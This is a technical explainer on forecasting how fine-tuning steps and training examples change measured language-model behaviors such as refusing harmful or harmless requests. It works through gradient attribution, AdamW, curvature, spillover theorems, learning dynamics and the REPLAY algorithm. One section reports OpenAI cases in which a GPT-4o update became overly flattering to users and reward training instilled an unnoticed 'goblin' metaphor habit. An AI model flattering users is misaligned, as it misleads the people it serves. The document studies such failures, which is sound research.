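Suppose a model with two parameters is trained by plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of three examples. The measure for refusing harmful requests has gradient (2, 1), and the measure for refusing harmless requests has gradient (1, 3).

| | Loss gradient | Effect on refusal of harmful requests | Effect on refusal of harmless requests |
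|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (−1, 0) | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Example 2 | (0, −1) | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Example 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| Whole batch (mean gradient) | (−0.667, 0) | 0.133 | 0.067 |

The step moves the first parameter by 0.067. The second parameter doesn't change, because examples 2 and 3 push it in opposite directions. These two examples have opposite effects, 0.100 and −0.067, which partly cancel in the total for harmless requests, so the total alone doesn't show them.

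Example 2 causes most of the unwanted refusals. If the developer drops it and still divides by three, the predicted changes become 0.100 and −0.033, which are the batch totals minus example 2's contributions. But training software normally divides by the number of remaining examples, which is now two, so the predicted changes are 0.150 and −0.050. Example 2 contributed positively to refusals of harmful requests, yet removing it increases them, because the weight on each of the other two examples rises from one third to one half. Something similar happened with the thermometers in the weather example.

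The developer should also keep the two measures separate. Adding the two columns into a single measure of refusals would rank example 2 first and example 3 last, but example 3 is the best of the three and example 2 the worst if the developer wants more refusals of harmful requests and fewer of harmless ones.

Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2026) ran into this problem with synthetic medical images in *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification*. Scores pooled over all classes did not correlate with the classifier's performance after training on the images. When they computed the scores by class, they found that an image typically helped its own class and hurt the others.

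### The correspondence with weather forecasting

The gradient of a training example contains a residual that is very close to an innovation. At each position in the desired response, the residual is the difference between the target values (1 for the token in the example, 0 for every other token in the vocabulary) and the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. *When Thoughts Become Memory* and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, both from 2026, each express the effect of a training step in terms of this residual.

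If the model gives the desired token a probability of 0.2, that token's residual is 0.8. At a probability of 0.99, the residual is 0.01, and training on the token changes very little. Training on a refusal that the model already produces reliably therefore has almost no effect, even if φ is very sensitive to the parameters involved. Similarly, an observation has almost no effect if the background already predicted its value.

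| Weather forecasting | One fine-tuning step | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Residual | Closely: both are differences between data and prediction |
| Gain | Scaled learning rate, ηP | Loosely: the gain allows for redundant data, while ηP does not |
| Forecast model | Remaining training | Nothing remains after a single step, so this part drops out |
| Forecast error | Behavior measure φ | Both are single numbers, but φ needs no later analysis |

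The gain and the scaled learning rate both determine how far a mismatch moves the estimate. The match between them is exact for the natural gradient method applied to one example at a time. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (2017) proves that this method is a special case of the extended Kalman filter, a data assimilation method that tracks the uncertainty of its own estimate. Natural gradient sets P to the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the parameters. According to *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026), the match requires the filter's uncertainty about the parameters to equal this inverse.

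AdamW doesn't meet the condition because it sets each parameter's scale from past gradients and ignores how the parameters interact. The difference shows up with duplicates. A thermometer as reliable as the background gets a weight of 1/2, and two such thermometers get a combined weight of 2/3. But if a training example appears twice in a batch of fixed size, plain gradient descent doubles its contribution to the update, and the first-order formula gives each copy full credit.

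The last row of the table shows an advantage for fine-tuning. The developer can compute φ from the model at any time, so they can predict Δφ before the step and check the prediction afterwards without waiting for a later analysis. Whether the change is desirable depends on what φ measures, which the developer decided in advance.

Lu and colleagues use a version of the one-step formula to describe how training on one prompt changes the response to another. Their version contains the residual and a matrix that measures how strongly a parameter change made for one prompt carries over to the other. Spillover is large when this matrix strongly links dangerous requests to similar harmless ones. They note that computing the matrix directly is infeasible for a model with 7 billion parameters. An adjoint calculation doesn't need the matrix because it uses the gradient of one chosen φ.

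### What Adam does to the split

AdamW doesn't step along the current gradient. It steps along a moving average, m = β₁m_old + (1 − β₁)g, and β₁ is commonly 0.9. Except near the start of a run, the current batch therefore supplies a tenth of the average and earlier batches supply the rest. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay and has strength λ. The prediction becomes

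Δφ ≈ −η ∇φᵀ(λθ + β₁ P m_old) − (1 − β₁)(η/B) Σ ∇φᵀ P gᵢ

If P is held fixed, only the last term depends on the examples in the current batch. The other terms would change φ even if the batch's gradient were zero. A developer needs the whole formula to predict how φ will change at this step, but only the last term to work out how much each example in the batch contributes.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, similarly separate history from the current gradient, but they add the history term to every example's score. As a result, the scores no longer add up to the effect of the step, though the ranking within a batch is unchanged.

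AdamW spreads a batch's effect over many steps. The batch's gradient gets a weight of 0.1 in the current step, 0.09 in the next, 0.081 in the one after that, and so on. If the learning rate, P and ∇φ stayed constant, about 65% of the batch's direct effect on φ would have occurred after ten steps, and nearly all of it eventually. So under AdamW the simple formula, Δφ ≈ −η∇φᵀPg, estimates the batch's total direct effect, and the first step produces about a tenth of it.

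P causes a further difficulty, because AdamW computes it from a moving average v of squared gradients that includes the current batch. Removing one example changes the scale that applies to all the others. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, worked out the first-order effect. Well into a run, dropping example i changes a parameter by approximately

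(η / (B√v)) × [(1 − β₁) − (1 − β₂) m g / v] × gᵢ

where m, g, v and gᵢ are the values for that parameter, and β₂ sets how slowly v changes. The first term in the brackets comes from the momentum and the second from the change of scale. Suppose m, g and √v are about equal, so that mg/v is 1. With β₂ = 0.999, which Deng and colleagues used to fine-tune a Llama model, the second term is 0.001 against 0.1 and hardly matters. With β₂ = 0.95, which they used for small image networks, it is 0.05 and halves the effect.

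The split works worst at the start of a run, when the optimizer has no past gradients to average. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about η, and the gradient determines only the direction. Xia and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that early steps stay close to this rule.

In the three-example batch, the first Adam step would move the first parameter by 0.1 and leave the second unchanged, so refusals of harmless requests would rise by 0.1. Dropping example 1 changes nothing, because the remaining gradients have the same signs. Dropping example 2 lowers the result by 0.3, and dropping example 3 raises it by 0.3. The effects of including examples 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0, 0.3 and −0.3, which add up to zero, although the batch as a whole has an effect of 0.1.

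Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by first training for four passes (epochs) over a random 5% of the data, then using the optimizer's averages from that warmup. The resulting scores describe steps in the middle of fine-tuning better than they describe the first step.

A rough P may be good enough for choosing helpful training examples, but it is riskier for predicting how much a step will change the model. When Ding and colleagues compared predicted scores with the actual effects of one-step Adam updates, the correlation was 0.84 for scores that assumed plain gradient descent and above 0.99 for scores that accounted for Adam. The choice of P mattered less when Xia and colleagues used the scores to select training data. Models trained on the selected data averaged 50.5 on three benchmarks with the Adam formula, 49.7 with plain gradients and 47.8 with only the signs of the gradients, compared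 with 46.0 for randomly chosen data.

LESS also differs from the formula in that it compares only the directions of gradients and ignores their sizes, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection. A forecast of Δφ has to keep the sizes, because in a batch that mixes one-sentence refusals with long helpful answers, each refusal may well move the model more than each answer.

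### When the step is too large

The one-step formula assumes that φ has the same slope along the whole step. *When Thoughts Become Memory* gives the exact error for plain gradient descent, which is η² times a term that depends on the curvature along the step. The predicted change is proportional to η, so for small steps, a learning rate ten times smaller makes the relative error about ten times smaller.

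Suppose that refusal of harmless requests has a curvature of 30 along the first parameter. This adds 15 times the square of that parameter's change to the predicted change in refusal. With plain gradient descent and η = 0.1, the parameter moves by 0.067. The prediction and the extra term are both 0.067, so the true change is 0.133, twice the prediction. With η = 0.01, the prediction is 0.0067 and the extra term is 0.00067, so the true change is 10% above the prediction.

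In the NASA system, the first-order estimate was about twice the true value because the slope of the error measure fell over the course of the change. Here the slope rises, so the estimate is half the true value. A developer therefore can't correct first-order predictions by multiplying them by a fixed factor.

Curvature also makes the examples' effects depend on each other. Examples 1 and 3 each push the first parameter by 0.033. Either push alone would add 0.017 through the curvature, but together they add 0.067. Half of that extra change can't be attributed to either example alone. Xia and colleagues note that the first-order split requires interactions within the batch to be negligible.

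*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) includes these interactions up to second order. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an example's effect over all subsets of the other examples. For a quadratic measure, the rule divides each joint effect equally between the two examples involved. The contributions to refusal of harmless requests become 0.067, 0.100 and −0.033, which add up to the true total of 0.133.

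Langland and Baker's method of averaging the slopes at both ends gives the same result. The slope along the first parameter is 1 before the step and 3 after it, so the average is 2. Using the gradient (2, 3) in the split gives exactly these three contributions. But computing the second slope requires first taking the step on a copy of the model.

In the steps researchers have measured, the error is usually closer to the case with the smaller learning rate. Wang and colleagues report relative errors generally below 10% for first-order predictions and below 4% for second-order ones on GPT-2, a small language model. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual one-step changes for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Both studies measured ordinary losses, so their results may not hold for measures of refusal.

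### Is a trial run simpler?

For one batch and one step, the developer could take the step on a copy of the model and measure φ. This takes about as much compute as the prediction, and the result is exact.

Predicting the effect of a single step can take more compute than trying the step and measuring the result. By a common rule of thumb, if a forward pass on one example takes 1 unit of compute, a forward and backward pass together take roughly 3. Suppose the batch has 32 examples and φ is an average over 200 test prompts. Both methods need the batch gradient, which takes 96 units. The prediction also needs the gradient of φ, which takes 600 units, for a total of 696. The trial instead needs φ before and after the step, which takes 200 units each time, for a total of 496. The trial also produces an updated model, on which the developer can measure any other behavior.

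With many candidates, however, prediction takes less compute than testing. Testing 1,000 examples separately takes 1,000 trial steps, each followed by a new measurement of φ, for a total of about 203,000 units. Prediction takes one gradient of φ and one gradient per example, for a total of 3,600 units. Each additional behavior adds 600 units and a gradient with one entry per model parameter, so the method is most practical when there are few behaviors.

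The prediction also gives the separate contributions of all 32 examples in a batch at once. A trial step gives only one number for the whole batch, so finding each example's contribution takes another 32 trial steps.

Ordinary training produces only the combined gradient of the batch, and computing those contributions with a separate backward pass for each example is slow. Wang and colleagues avoid the separate passes. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one token is the outer product of two vectors, the input to the layer and the gradient of the loss at its output. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the product of two shorter inner products. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the software computes two inner products of length 4,096 instead of one of length 16.8 million. For texts of more than one token, it sums these products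 over pairs of tokens.

Backpropagation already computes both vectors, so training with these scores took Wang and colleagues little more time than ordinary training and was over 30 times faster than using separate passes. Ding and colleagues adapted the technique to AdamW. On the smallest GPT-2 model, training ran at 95% of its normal speed with almost no extra memory, compared with 28% of normal speed when using separate passes.

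Xia and colleagues compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers and store the results for about 270,000 examples. To select data for a new task, they only have to compute gradients for a few examples of that task.

For reinforcement learning, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) computes one gradient from a set of good solutions and scores each attempt the model has just made by comparing its gradient with that one. The method discards attempts with negative scores before updating the model and gives more weight to those with high scores. Models trained this way did better than ordinarily trained ones on nearly all the reported benchmarks. This suggests that the scores help identify which attempts are useful, but it doesn't test whether they predict the size of the change.

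Some methods compare many candidates without a linear approximation. Deng and colleagues describe one, MATES, which measures the effects of some candidates directly and trains a small model to estimate the effects of others. A developer can also combine prediction with trial steps. In the example with 1,000 candidates, predicting every effect and then running trial steps for the 20 candidates with the largest predicted effects would take about 7,700 units, less than 4% of the units needed to test every candidate.

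## Choosing which behaviors to measure and finding those nobody listed

Every calculation so far requires the developer to have a suitable φ already. Refusal is easy to turn into a number with a gradient, because most refusals begin with one of a few stock phrases. Sycophancy is harder, because judging it requires reading the whole response.

### Measures with a gradient

For each model, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) selects the tokens most likely to begin a refusal and adds up their probabilities at the first position of the response. If P is this sum, the measure is the log-odds:

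φ = log(P / (1 − P))

One pass through the model gives the score for a prompt, without generating a response. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the same score for models that also read images, because it picks up changes in the tendency to refuse that a yes-or-no refusal rate misses.

Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. This helps detect a tendency before it appears in responses, but it can make an average misleading. Suppose a batch raises the probability of refusing one harmless prompt from 0.1% to 1% and lowers it for another from 60% to 40%. The average log-odds rise by 0.75, although the average probability of refusal falls from about 30% to about 20%. A developer who cares about the number of refusals could use P itself instead of its log-odds.

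The result also depends on the chosen tokens. *Steering to Say No* gives "I" as an example of a refusal token, but many ordinary replies begin with it. Lu and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of whole phrases from a fixed list, such as "It is not ethical". Their list still includes "No," which can begin a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question.

A second kind of measure is the log-probability of a reference answer, which is minus the loss on that answer. It works for any behavior that someone can illustrate with a sample response. For example, the log-probability of a reference refusal minus that of a reference answer that complies gives the log-odds of the first against the second. But this difference covers only those two wordings, and a model can refuse in many others.

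A third kind uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. The developer averages the activations over prompts the model refuses and subtracts the average over prompts it answers. The difference gives a direction, and φ is the inner product of the activations with that direction.

Such a direction is hard to interpret. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied cases in which Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer because it lacked the knowledge. The difference of averages also reflected the topics of the questions. A direction from a trained classifier was cleaner, but it mainly tracked the words that open a refusal, and its top ten tokens were all variants of "as". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differ, so one projection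 doesn't cover every kind of refusal. Safety refusals were more similar to each other than to refusals caused by the model's limited abilities.

### Scoring sampled responses

*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to start each refusal with a special token. Because the token doesn't guarantee a refusal, the study used another language model as a judge to measure refusal rates. A judge scores finished text, so backpropagation can't carry a gradient from the score to the trained model's parameters.

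The average score does have a gradient. If the model writes response y with probability p(y) and the judge gives it the score r(y), the average score is E[r] = Σ p(y) r(y). The parameters affect only p, and ∇p equals p ∇log p, so

∇E[r] = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[r ∇log p]

To use the score-function estimator, the developer samples responses and has a judge score each one. The developer then multiplies each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability and averages the results. The judge can be a person, a program or another model.

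The estimate is right on average but noisy. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of refusing, and the judge scores a refusal 1 and anything else 0. Each sampled refusal contributes 1 − P, where P is the probability of refusing, and each other response contributes 0. The average is P(1 − P), which is the correct slope, but the standard deviation of a single sample is √((1 − P)/P) times the slope. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the slope takes 100 responses if the model refuses half the time and 9,900 if it refuses 1% of the time. Rare behaviors, which often matter most for safety, are therefore the hardest to measure this way.

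Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because ∇log p averages to zero. In this example, subtracting the mean score removes all the noise when P is 50% but almost none when P is 1%.

Long responses also make the gradient estimate noisier, because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token. If the first five tokens of a 200-token response determine whether it is a refusal, the other 195 terms add noise but contribute nothing on average. The developer can avoid sampling noise by measuring the log-odds of the first token instead, since their gradient can be computed exactly, but they are only a rough proxy for the behavior.

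Checking a prediction by sampling has the same problem. With a refusal rate near 50%, comparing 5,000 responses from before a step with 5,000 from after it estimates the change in that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. The effect of a single step could easily be smaller.

### What a proxy leaves out

In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) investigated which training examples make a model better or worse at solving math problems. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small set of worked solutions, and compared its answers to 500 math problems before and after. From this they identified the problems the model had newly learned to solve and those it could no longer solve.

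Answer correctness has no gradient, so the researchers instead used the cross-entropy loss on the text the fine-tuned model had written for each problem. A training example counted as helpful if it made the correct solutions more probable, and as harmful if it made the wrong ones more probable. They then removed the worst-scoring examples and fine-tuned again.

| Fine-tuning data | GSM8K (school math) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
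|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 29.7% |
| All of LIMO | 77.2% | 12.0% |
| 10% removed at random | 78.4% | 15.1% |
| 10% removed using both groups' scores | 81.1% | 16.5% |

The scores seem to contain some information about correctness, since using them to choose which examples to remove worked better than removing examples at random. But Humane and colleagues ran each setting only once, so part of the 2.7-point difference on GSM8K may be chance. When they used the same selection to train a model from another family, no method was consistently best.

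The loss is an imperfect stand-in for correctness. Changing one digit can make a solution wrong while hardly affecting its loss, and a correct solution in different words can have a high loss.

The last column shows a larger omission. Fine-tuning on math cut the GPQA score by more than half, and removing the worst-scoring examples recovered only a small part of the loss. The example scores could not have shown this drop directly because they were based only on math problems. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so a score of 12% suggests that many responses never reached a usable answer, which is a different failure from forgetting science.

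### Averages that hide opposite changes

When φ averages over prompts, changes in opposite directions can cancel. If a batch raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.5 on fifty medical questions and lowers them by 0.5 on fifty chemistry questions, the predicted change in φ over all hundred questions is zero.

Humane and colleagues avoided some of this by scoring the newly solved and newly failed problems separately. They could form these groups only after fine-tuning, so a forecaster has to group prompts another way, such as by topic. The forecaster can also keep a separate gradient for each prompt. This needs no extra backward passes, because the average gradient already requires one for each prompt, but it takes far more memory unless the software compresses the gradients.

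Changes can also cancel out within one prompt. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the two most likely tokens swap probabilities, the entropy stays the same even though the most likely token has changed. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) criticizes entropy-based metrics for missing shifts of this kind and tracks the most likely candidates individually.

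### Behaviors nobody listed

An adjoint calculation reports only on measures that someone wrote down. Better proxies and finer groups don't change this.

OpenAI has described two cases in which its measurements didn't cover the behavior that changed. The first was an update to GPT-4o that made the model overly flattering. According to OpenAI's May 2025 post *Expanding on sycophancy*, the offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it.

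Hardly anyone would have thought to list the second behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, a post from April 2026, explains that training for a "Nerdy" personality had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The habit grew over several generations of models without showing up as a falling evaluation score or a spiking training metric. OpenAI applied these rewards only to the Nerdy personality, but Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the habit spread to other parts of its models. Writing a φ for the goblin metaphors would have been easy once someone had noticed them.

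Choosing a φ that measures the total change in the model's outputs does not avoid the problem, because the first-order prediction is then zero for every batch. Any smooth measure of distance from the current model is zero at the current model and positive everywhere else, so its slope there is zero.

A tangent-linear calculation works better here. The developer chooses one proposed update, Δθ, and estimates how it changes the outputs on every test prompt:

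ΔF(x) ≈ J(x)Δθ

F(x) is the list of scores, called logits, that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the slope of each logit with respect to each parameter. Software can compute the product of J(x) and a parameter change in one forward pass per prompt.

The result is a predicted change in every logit at every position, which is too much to read, so the developer needs a way to find the prompts that changed most. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For small changes, it is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Variance squares each change's deviation from the mean, so opposite changes don't cancel. The slope of the divergence is zero at the original model, so the developer calculates the divergence from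 the predicted logit changes instead.

This score still favors common tokens. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 10% and its logit rises by 1, the score is 0.045. If the probability of the word "goblin" rises tenfold, from about 0.01% to 0.1%, the score is less than 0.0003. A developer looking for rare behaviors would also have to sort by the change in the logits.

A trial step gives the exact change for about as much compute as a linear prediction, but linear predictions can be added together. After one set of passes for each of two batches, the developer can predict the effect of any mixture of the two, as long as the changes are small.

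The developer can also combine the forward and backward calculations. They first use a forward pass or a trial step to find prompts whose outputs change unexpectedly. After reading them, they write a φ to measure what changed and use an adjoint pass to find the training examples responsible. This search covers only the prompts on the test list, but collecting varied prompts is easier than guessing every behavior in advance.

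### Why unrelated behaviors change

A model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so a change made for one task can affect others. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions this is unavoidable. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs on a chosen set of other inputs:

spillover = ½ E‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

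Their theorem uses two further ideas. The *fine-tuning tangent space* is the set of parameter changes that one can build by adding up multiples of the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. Gradient descent initially moves within this space. The *tangent-space overlap*, γ, describes how strongly movement in this space affects the other inputs. For each direction in the space, take the root-mean-square change in the other outputs per unit of movement, to first order. γ is the smallest of these values. If the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples can be scaled as they stand, the theorem gives

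spillover ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / σ_max)²

Here r₀ is the list of gaps between the model's current outputs on the fine-tuning examples and their new targets, σ_max is the largest change in those outputs that moving the parameters by one unit can cause, and c is a constant. To close the gaps, the parameters have to move by at least about ‖r₀‖/σ_max. Each unit of that movement changes the other outputs by at least about γ.

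Suppose a model takes two numbers as input, multiplies each by its own parameter and adds the results. The fine-tuning example has the input (1, 0), and its output has to rise by 2, so gradient descent raises the first parameter by 2. The other inputs are (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3), which are equally common. Their outputs change by +1 and −1, so the average change is zero, but the spillover is ½. Here γ is 0.5, ‖r₀‖ is 2 and σ_max is 1, so the bound with c = ½ is also ½.

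The same example shows why small parameter movement is not enough to prevent spillover. Multiplying all the inputs by 10 also multiplies γ and σ_max by 10, so the first parameter has to rise by only 0.2, a tenth as much as before, but the other two outputs still change by +1 and −1. Stopping training halfway would reduce the spillover but leave half of the intended change undone.

#### What the theorem assumes

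The proof covers gradient descent on a squared-error loss, run until the model fits every fine-tuning example. Language models usually train with AdamW on cross-entropy, and training often stops before the model fits every example. The proof also requires that the gradients of the different outputs be linearly independent, and that the gaps be small enough that the Jacobian barely changes during training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) gives some support for the last condition by showing that fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the original parameters becomes equivalent to learning with a linearized model.

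One step of the proof also shows that the root-mean-square error of the tangent-linear prediction is at most β‖Δθ‖²/√3, where β describes how quickly the Jacobian changes as the parameters move. As in the one-step case, the bound shrinks with the square of the update's size. A developer would need to know β to use the bound as an error bar, and β is hard to establish for a large model.

The bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows because γ is a minimum over the tangent space. Each new example adds directions to that space, so γ can only stay the same or fall. Suppose the model in the example has a third parameter that the other inputs never use, and a second fine-tuning example depends only on that parameter. Then γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, although the first example causes as much spillover as before.

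For a language model, the space grows very quickly because each logit at each position adds a direction. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, a thousand refusals of 50 tokens each would add up to 6.5 billion directions. That is close to the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the theorem is meant for cases with far fewer directions. The theorem explains why a small edit can have wide effects, but it can't give a useful forecast for a dataset of this size.

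#### Experiments on simple models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two populations of inputs, A and B. Each lay close to a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. They trained a model on both populations, then fine-tuned it on 32 examples from A with altered targets and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

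| Model | Spillover with no shared directions | Spillover with all directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| One attention layer and a small network | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Spillover closely followed the measured tangent-space overlap in both models. Fine-tuning used the Adam optimizer, so the pattern held outside the theorem's exact conditions. With 100 examples, a penalty on distance from the original parameters greatly reduced the movement in the attention model, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

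In another experiment, Awasthi and colleagues gave both populations the same average input and gradually increased the spread of B. Spillover grew as B moved farther from the fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning can also change outputs for distant inputs. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because in a linear model the same parameter change alters the output more when the input is larger. The researchers did not test language models, and they write that confirming their explanation in those models needs a more detailed study.

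The measure also doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. If the other inputs are dangerous requests missing from the training set, a developer wants the model's responses to change.

### How learning one answer shifts others

To know whether a change is good, the developer needs its direction as well as its size. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyze how learning one answer changes the probabilities of others. For a single training example x and another input x′, one step of gradient descent gives

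Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

G is the residual with its sign reversed. K is the product of the two inputs' Jacobians. Lu and colleagues use this matrix to describe how learning carries over from one prompt to another. It is unrelated to the gain in the weather formulas. A subtracts a weighted average so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a thesis that extends this work, illustrates the formula with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, the network gives the label "4" a higher probability when shown a 9, which looks similar. Its output for a 0 hardly changes.

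Lu and colleagues found a similar link between toxic prompts and harmless ones that look toxic. They estimated the size of K for 25 prompts of each kind, and it was high and fairly stable throughout refusal training. They then added a stage before refusal training to push apart the model's activations for the two kinds of prompts. With this stage, Llama-3-8B answered 85% of the harmless prompts on one benchmark, OR-Bench, up from 59%. Its share of safe responses to toxic prompts fell only from 93% to 91%. Weakening the link reduced the spillover, which supports the explanation, although the extra stage may have changed other things too.

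#### Pushing an answer down

Some training methods also lower the probability of unwanted answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ren shows that lowering an answer's probability can have an unintended "squeezing effect", in which most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely.

Suppose three answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a training step pushes down the last one. With the logits as the only parameters and a learning rate of 1, the new probabilities are about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second answer loses about half its probability, although no training example mentioned it. The effect is worse when the rejected answer was already improbable. A developer who measures only the rejected answer would see the intended drop but miss the second answer's drop, which is larger in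 percentage points.

#### Rises that turn into falls

Ren and Sutherland also followed whole fine-tuning runs on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability the models assigned to various responses to 500 of the prompts.

- The answer in the training data became steadily more probable.
- Rephrased versions of it first became more probable, then less.
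- Scrambled, ungrammatical versions became less probable from the start.
- Answers to other training questions kept becoming more probable, even though they didn't fit the prompt.

Ren explains the changing probability of the rephrasings by two opposing effects. Learning an answer pushes up the probability of similar answers, but it also pushes down the probability of every other answer, because the probabilities must add up to 1. As the model learns the answer, the residual shrinks and the upward push weakens, until the downward push is stronger. Ren suggests that the growing probability of answers to other questions may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase from the wrong context.

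This matters for a φ built from a reference answer. If the reference refusal is worded differently from the refusals in the training data, its probability may rise early in training and fall later, even while the model refuses more often. One-step predictions made early and late in the run would then have opposite signs, even if each was accurate for its own step.

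## Carrying the prediction through a whole training run

A fine-tuning run has hundreds or thousands of steps. Adding up one-step predictions, as TracIn does, leaves out how an example changes later steps. Those steps can undo, preserve or enlarge the example's effect.

### What later steps do to an early change

Suppose an example shifts the parameters by a small amount Δ. In plain gradient descent, the next step subtracts η times the gradient of its own batch. The shift alters that gradient by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how each slope of the loss changes as each parameter changes. After the step, the shift is

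Δ − ηHΔ = (I − ηH)Δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step adds another factor of this kind, with its own H. If example i is in the batch at step k of a run with T steps, its effect on φ at the end is

Δφ ≈ −(η/B) ∇φᵀ (I − ηH_T) … (I − ηH_{k+2}) (I − ηH_{k+1}) gᵢ

This is the one-step formula with extra factors in the middle. These factors serve the same purpose as the adjoint of the forecast model in meteorology.

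Each factor multiplies the shift along a given direction by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the later batch's loss in that direction. If the loss is flat, the shift stays the same. If the loss curves downward, the shift grows. If it curves upward, the later batch pulls the parameters back and the shift shrinks, unless ηh is greater than 2, in which case the shift changes sign and grows at every step.

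The final effect can therefore have the opposite sign from the immediate one. Suppose a batch raises two parameters by 0.1 each, and φ rises by 1 per unit of the first and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second. Right after the step, φ is 0.05 higher. If η = 0.1 and the loss in later training has curvature 0.5 along the first parameter and 0 along the second, each later step multiplies the first shift by 0.95 and leaves the second unchanged. After 100 steps, the first shift has almost vanished, and φ is about 0.05 lower than it would have been without the batch.

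The adjoint calculation multiplies the factors from the left, starting with ∇φ, so a single pass covers every example. With AdamW, an example also changes the optimizer's moving averages, so each factor becomes a larger matrix that covers both the parameters and the averages.

### The REPLAY algorithm

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm called REPLAY that does this calculation exactly. Differentiating the end of a run by following every update step is called unrolled differentiation. To find the effect of every training example on φ, REPLAY works as follows:

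1. Compute the gradient of φ with respect to the final state, meaning the parameters and the optimizer's memory.
2. Reload the state from just before the last step, along with that step's batch.
3. Compute how φ would respond if each example in the batch had slightly more weight in this step, and add the result to that example's total.
4. Carry the gradient back through the step, so that it gives the sensitivity of φ to the reloaded state.
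5. Move one step back and repeat until the start of the run.

With plain gradient descent, step 3 multiplies the inner product of the carried gradient and gᵢ by −η/B. Step 4 multiplies the carried gradient by I − ηH. If the run uses an example several times, the contributions from each use are added together.

A model with one parameter illustrates the procedure. The parameter θ starts at 0, and φ is θ itself. Two identical examples each have the loss ½(θ − 4)², so the slope is θ − 4 and the curvature is 1. Training on them one at a time with η = 0.5 moves θ from 0 to 2 and then to 3.

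The backward pass starts with a carried gradient of 1. The slope was −2 when the run used the second example, so that example contributes 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. The factor 1 − 0.5 then halves the carried gradient. The slope was −4 when the run used the first example, so that example contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. Both contributions are correct, since removing either example makes the run end at 2 instead of 3. TracIn would assign 2 to the first example and 1 to the second, which is how far each one moved θ at the time. The two correct contributions add up to 2, but removing both examples would lower θ by 3, because each example has a larger effect when the other is missing.

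#### Time and memory

The backward pass needs the states of the run in reverse order, and storing them all is rarely practical. AdamW keeps three numbers per parameter, so at four bytes per number, one state of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 84 gigabytes and a thousand states take about 84 terabytes.

REPLAY saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier saved state. This works only if training is deterministic, with the same data order and random choices each time. REPLAY divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment the same way, and repeats this as it works back through the run. For T steps, it stores on the order of k log_k T states and runs the training 1 + log_k T times in total. With 1,024 steps, k = 2 requires about 20 states and 11 runs, while k = 32 requires about 64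 states and 3 runs.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for data attribution, adds a variant whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of steps and whose storage grows with the square root of that number.

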